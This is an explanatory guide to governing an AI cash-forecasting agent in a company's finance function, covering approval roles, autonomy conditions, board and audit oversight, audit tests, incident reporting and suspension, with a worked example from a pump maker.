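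COSO offers a good test for any named owner, which is whether the person has the authority to make changes as well as responsibility for the results. An Architect who can't get the agent's data corrected fails this test, and so does a treasurer who can't withdraw a forecast.

KPMG, another consulting firm, takes a position close to the Architect view. It holds that accountability for AI systems rests with "the people who set them in motion", who could include the designer, the executive who approved the system and the person who switched it on. Uniqus more precisely proposes naming separate owners for the business process, the technology, the controls and the acceptance of risk. The disagreement between Arzenton and the rest of the paper leaves out the owner of the risk, the person who knew the agent could be wrong about late payments and decided the benefit was worth it. At the pump maker,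 that person is the chief financial officer.

When four owners share the approval, each can blame another, so the register should list what each is accountable for, as the table above does. FP&A Trends Group describes a consumer goods company that moved towards this by making a central team responsible for the whole planning process. Aaron Shifrin, who described the change, says the usual mistake is to make people accountable only for the steps. The example shows that a company can separate running the process from advising the business, but not whether the forecasts improved.

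### One approval from request to expiry

Since the pump maker reduced its agent's autonomy, the agent has worked on the 13-week cash forecast at level 3. It alerts a treasury analyst when bank balances or customer payments look unusual. The analyst runs the forecast each Monday, and the head of FP&A approves it for publication. In March, the head of FP&A asks to move the agent to level 4, where it would run and publish the forecast by itself every Monday at 7 a.m.

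The head of FP&A expects the requested change to save three hours of staff time a week, worth about $19,000 a year. The treasurer would also get the forecast before approving the day's payments, rather than that afternoon. The agent has run for 26 weeks in shadow mode and 26 with full review, and none of its four-week-ahead forecasts missed actual cash by more than $1 million. The request lists the systems that use the forecast and explains how a planner would replace the agent if it failed. It also rates the company 4 on all six dimensions of readiness, which would allow level 4.

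The risk manager conducting the challenge reports to the company's top lawyer, so the chief financial officer does not control the manager's pay or budget. The manager has two weeks, access to the agent's logs and permission to talk to anyone, and finds four problems.

The 52 clean forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each covers 13 weeks and a year contains only four such periods that do not overlap. Also, no large customer paid late that year, so the risk manager adds an invented case to the test copy, in which the largest customer tells its account manager that it will pay 30 days late. The agent still forecasts payment on the contract date because it has no access to that conversation.

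The risk manager lowers the readiness score for roles and skills to 3 because only one planner has prepared the cash forecast by hand in the past year, and that planner is about to go on leave. The lower score rules out level 4 until a second planner can prepare the forecast by hand.

The list of systems leaves out the pump maker's bank, which receives every published cash forecast by automatic email at 8 a.m. under a loan agreement. If the agent published an alarming mistake, the treasurer would have one hour to catch it before the email went out.

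The request also combines permission to start the forecast with permission to publish it. Starting and preparing the forecast automatically saves two of the three hours. The risk manager suggests granting permission to start the forecast and leaving publication to the treasurer. The head of FP&A replies that the treasurer is often in meetings on Monday morning, when other staff need the forecast to plan payments.

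A multinational in the FP&A Trends Group paper uses a "Three in the Box" model, in which an AI specialist, the process owner and a business representative evaluate each redesign before the company spends money on it. All three have useful knowledge, but they may also all want the project to go ahead. They would be well suited to writing the request, but someone outside the project should challenge it.

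One internal auditor also reads the request and advises the company to log which limits the software checked before each publication. The auditor gives no opinion on whether to approve the change.

**The decision.** The chief financial officer approves publication inside the company, subject to these conditions:

- Before the change, a second planner prepares two forecasts by hand, and the finance systems manager turns off the automatic email to the bank.
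- The treasurer sends the bank its copy and still approves every deposit.
- The treasurer reviews a forecast before publication if cash in any week is more than $2 million away from the last forecast a person approved. The same applies if cash falls below $8 million, which is $2 million above the loan's minimum.
- The treasurer approves every fourth forecast whatever it contains, and that forecast becomes the new basis for comparison.
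- Each Friday, sales staff tell treasury about any of the ten largest customers that expect to pay late, and an analyst enters the new dates.

Under these conditions, a published forecast informs people but does not move money or reach anyone outside the company, so it is reasonable to try to save the remaining hour. If the treasurer had refused to review the exceptions, the risk manager's narrower proposal would have been better.

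The permission expires on 30 September. If nobody has renewed it by then, the software returns the agent to level 3. Without that automatic change, a busy department could ignore the date for years.

The register records the request, the risk manager's findings, the auditor's advice, the conditions, and the chief financial officer's reason for rejecting the narrower proposal. Uniqus suggests asking whether reviewers could produce evidence of their challenges as well as their approvals. The test with the invented late payment is such evidence, because anyone can repeat it.

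| Part in the approval | Who | Limit on the role |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Head of FP&A | Cannot approve the request or change the agent's settings |
| Challenges | Risk manager | Can veto the request but must say what would lift the veto |
| Advises | One internal auditor and the IT security team | Do not sign |
| Decides | Chief financial officer | Cannot overrule the risk manager's veto |
| Hears the decision | Treasurer and sales director at once, audit committee at its next meeting | Treasurer can refuse the review duties before the permission starts |
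| Tests the result | A different internal auditor | Took no part in the advice |

### A bank and a small firm

A bank would divide the work in much the same way but give more of it to specialists. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a vendor paper, proposes that the first line own and run agents, the second line set standards and challenge them, and the third line provide assurance. The bank's treasury could propose the agent, and a model validation team would test it. Depending on the bank's rules, a committee might decide instead of one executive, but it should still name the person who accepts the risk.

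The bank might also reach a different answer. IBM proposes mandatory human-in-the-loop controls for agents in its two highest risk tiers. An agent's tier depends on how much it affects results, how widely the company uses it and whether it affects outsiders. An agent that forecasts whether a bank can meet withdrawals would probably fall into one of those two tiers. Under IBM's proposal, the bank would have to keep a person in the process even if its agent had the same record as the pump maker's.

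IBM also points out that risk departments use agents themselves while having to challenge those used by other departments. If the risk department wants an agent to forecast the bank's losses, its own staff shouldn't be the only people who challenge the request. A validation team that did not build or use the agent could also challenge it, provided the team's head doesn't report to the person making the request.

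The US guidance on model risk does not cover AI agents, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to them. For models the guidance does cover, the consultancy iason says internal audit should evaluate the whole framework rather than repeat the validators' tests. A bank could reasonably divide the work on agents the same way. Smaller banks typically use internal practices suited to their size and risks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

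A firm with 60 employees may have a finance director, a bookkeeper and an owner who runs the business, but no risk department or internal auditors. The Three Lines Model allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line roles. Uniqus also accepts combined roles in smaller companies, as long as it remains clear who owns the process, who runs the technology, who owns the controls and who provides independent challenge.

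In this firm, the finance director could propose the change and the operations manager could challenge it before the owner decides. The operations manager doesn't need to understand the model to ask which customers usually pay late, or what happens if the finance director is ill. Once a year, an outside accountant tests whether the agent, which they did not help to set up, has stayed within its limits.

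Letting the agent publish forecasts without approval may not be worth the cost. If the bookkeeper spends 15 minutes a week approving the forecast at $60 an hour, removing that step saves $780 a year. But having an outside accountant check the agent for six hours at $200 an hour costs $1,200. In that case, the firm should let the agent prepare the forecast and have a person approve it.

### What the board and its committees do

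The board should set the limits within which management decides. The pump maker's board might rule that no agent may send a forecast outside the company, and that only the chief executive may allow an agent to commit more than $1 million without a person's approval. The board should leave individual decisions, such as whether one agent may publish on Mondays, to management. If it made them itself, it would have to rely on management's account of the details and would find it harder to criticise management if a decision went wrong.

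Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to auditors, recommends that the board or its audit committee approve the company's AI policies and a clear statement of how much risk the company accepts. This division of responsibility is sensible, but a policy that asks only for "appropriate human oversight" would place no new limits on the pump maker's managers. The policy's limits have to be specific enough for an auditor to identify a breach.

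The audit committee is a natural choice to oversee a forecasting agent at a company like the pump maker, because it already oversees financial reporting and internal audit. A bank may give oversight of the same agent to its risk committee, especially if the agent forecasts whether the bank could run out of cash. If both committees have an interest, one should take the lead, because otherwise each may assume that the other has read the report.

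KPMG recommends using existing finance, risk and audit committees and adding a dedicated AI or ethics committee for technical scrutiny. COSO suggests that a committee with members from, for example, legal, compliance, IT and risk could receive regular reports and pass relevant information to the board. COSO's examples don't include finance, and a committee without a finance member might examine the agent's security carefully but never ask whether the company's lender receives the agent's forecast.

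Many companies would have to create these arrangements while already introducing agents. A Deloitte article on COSO's guidance cites figures showing that 25% of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. Deloitte sells help with AI governance, and the figures measure whether organisations consider their governance complete or mature, not whether it prevents mistakes.

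The case for any particular way of sharing the approval is similarly weak. The arguments above come from professional bodies, consultancies, vendors and practitioners, and none is based on a comparison of error rates under different approval arrangements. The case against an auditor's signature is still strong, because the conflict of interest is plain without an experiment. It is much less certain that a risk manager's veto prevents more losses than advice would. A large company could test this by giving its risk managers a veto in some divisions and only an advisory role in others, then comparing serious errors and delays.

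### Reports after the approval

Uniqus propose six recurring topics for management's reports to the audit committee. The pump maker's report for the six months to September could fit on one page:

- **Exposure:** one agent publishes without a prompt. It has published 20 cash forecasts, and the treasurer approved another six first.
- **Changes:** the vendor updated the model once, in July. The old and new versions ran side by side for four weeks before the company switched.
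- **Incidents:** in August, the agent published a forecast that should have gone to the treasurer first.
- **Assurance:** internal audit tested the conditions in June, and a planner last prepared the forecast by hand in September.
- **Horizon:** the vendor will retire the current model in nine months.
- **Frontier:** the company's accounting software now includes an agent that nobody at the company requested. It is switched off.

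Software updates can introduce agents that never went through approval. Uniqus treats any agent in use but missing from the company's register as a gap in its controls, and recommends checking regularly that the register is complete.

The risk manager, rather than the forecasting agent, should write this report, and internal audit should check it against the logs. KPMG describe agents that are beginning to write board papers and pick out their main themes. But if the pump maker's agent summarised its own incidents, the committee would be relying on the system it was trying to oversee.

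### What internal audit tests

Uniqus wants internal audit to evaluate how the company approves, monitors and changes an agent, not to repeat the agent's work. An auditor who rebuilt the cash forecast would spend days finding small differences and might never notice that the treasurer had stopped reading the exceptions.

The pump maker's audit programme has five tests. First, the auditor compares all 26 forecasts with the conditions, rather than a sample, because a simple program can do this in minutes. Second, the auditor enters a $3 million fall in cash in a test copy of the software and checks that it holds the forecast for the treasurer. Third, the auditor asks the treasurer to show what they examined in two of the forecasts they approved. Fourth, the auditor looks in the planning and treasury systems for agents that are not in the register. Fifth, someone suspends the agent without warning,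 and the auditor times how long it takes to remove the agent's access and publish a forecast by hand.

KPMG estimates that AI could do up to 80% of finance control testing, which could free auditors to interview people. But an audit tool built on the same model and data as the forecasting agent might miss the same problems, so the auditor should do at least the interviews and the search for missing agents without relying on it.

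### Incidents, reapproval and suspension

A failed check is an incident even if it causes no loss. In August, the check failed to send the forecast to the treasurer. The finance systems manager had renamed a data field, and the software treated the missing comparison as zero. The forecast turned out to be right, but the pump maker should report the failure as seriously as a wrong forecast, because the same fault could let a $6 million error through the following week.

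COSO recommends deciding in advance who must hear about an incident and how quickly. At the pump maker, the treasurer and the risk manager hear about any breach of the conditions the same day. If a wrong forecast reaches the bank or affects a payment, the chief financial officer also hears that day, and the chair of the audit committee within two days. Less serious incidents go into the quarterly report. The risk manager then looks for a shared cause, because three small errors in three departments may look harmless even if they all came from one data source.

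At the Tapestry Networks meetings, Rodriguez suggested asking the people who receive these reports whether they wish they had heard about anything from the past year sooner. If the audit committee chair says yes, the reporting thresholds are too high.

After a change to an agent, the company has to decide whether the original approval still applies. IBM's proposal allows for a new certification after a material change. The finance systems manager sends each change to the risk manager, who decides whether it is material. Sending every change back to the chief financial officer would make people reluctant to report small ones. A spelling correction in the commentary goes ahead, while a new model, a higher limit or a new data source goes through the full approval process again.

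A change can be material even if the agent itself stays the same. If purchasing started using the cash forecast to decide when to pay suppliers, the same output would commit far more money. The head of purchasing should need permission to connect to the forecast, and the risk manager should treat the connection as a change to the approval. A change of treasurer is also material, because the conditions depend on the treasurer's reviews. The agent should return to level 3 until the new treasurer has read and accepted the conditions.

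Uniqus warns that an agent may store reviewers' corrections and use them later, so its behavior can change even when its underlying model stays the same. If the treasurer lowers expected receipts every week in December, the agent might keep lowering them in March. The company should decide which corrections the agent may learn from automatically, and a person should review the accumulated changes before each renewal.

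Suspending the agent has to be faster than the approval process. The treasurer, the head of FP&A and the risk manager can each stop it alone, without a meeting or proof that something is wrong. A planner then publishes the forecast by hand, so a needless suspension wastes a few hours. Before the agent can restart, the person who found the problem or their deputy has to explain in writing what happened, the risk manager has to agree that the cause is fixed, and the chief financial officer has to approve the restart.

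Internal auditors should not have the power to suspend the agent in ordinary use, because stopping it is a management decision that they may later have to examine. An auditor who finds a serious fault should call the risk manager at once. If the risk manager does nothing, the head of internal audit should call the chair of the audit committee.
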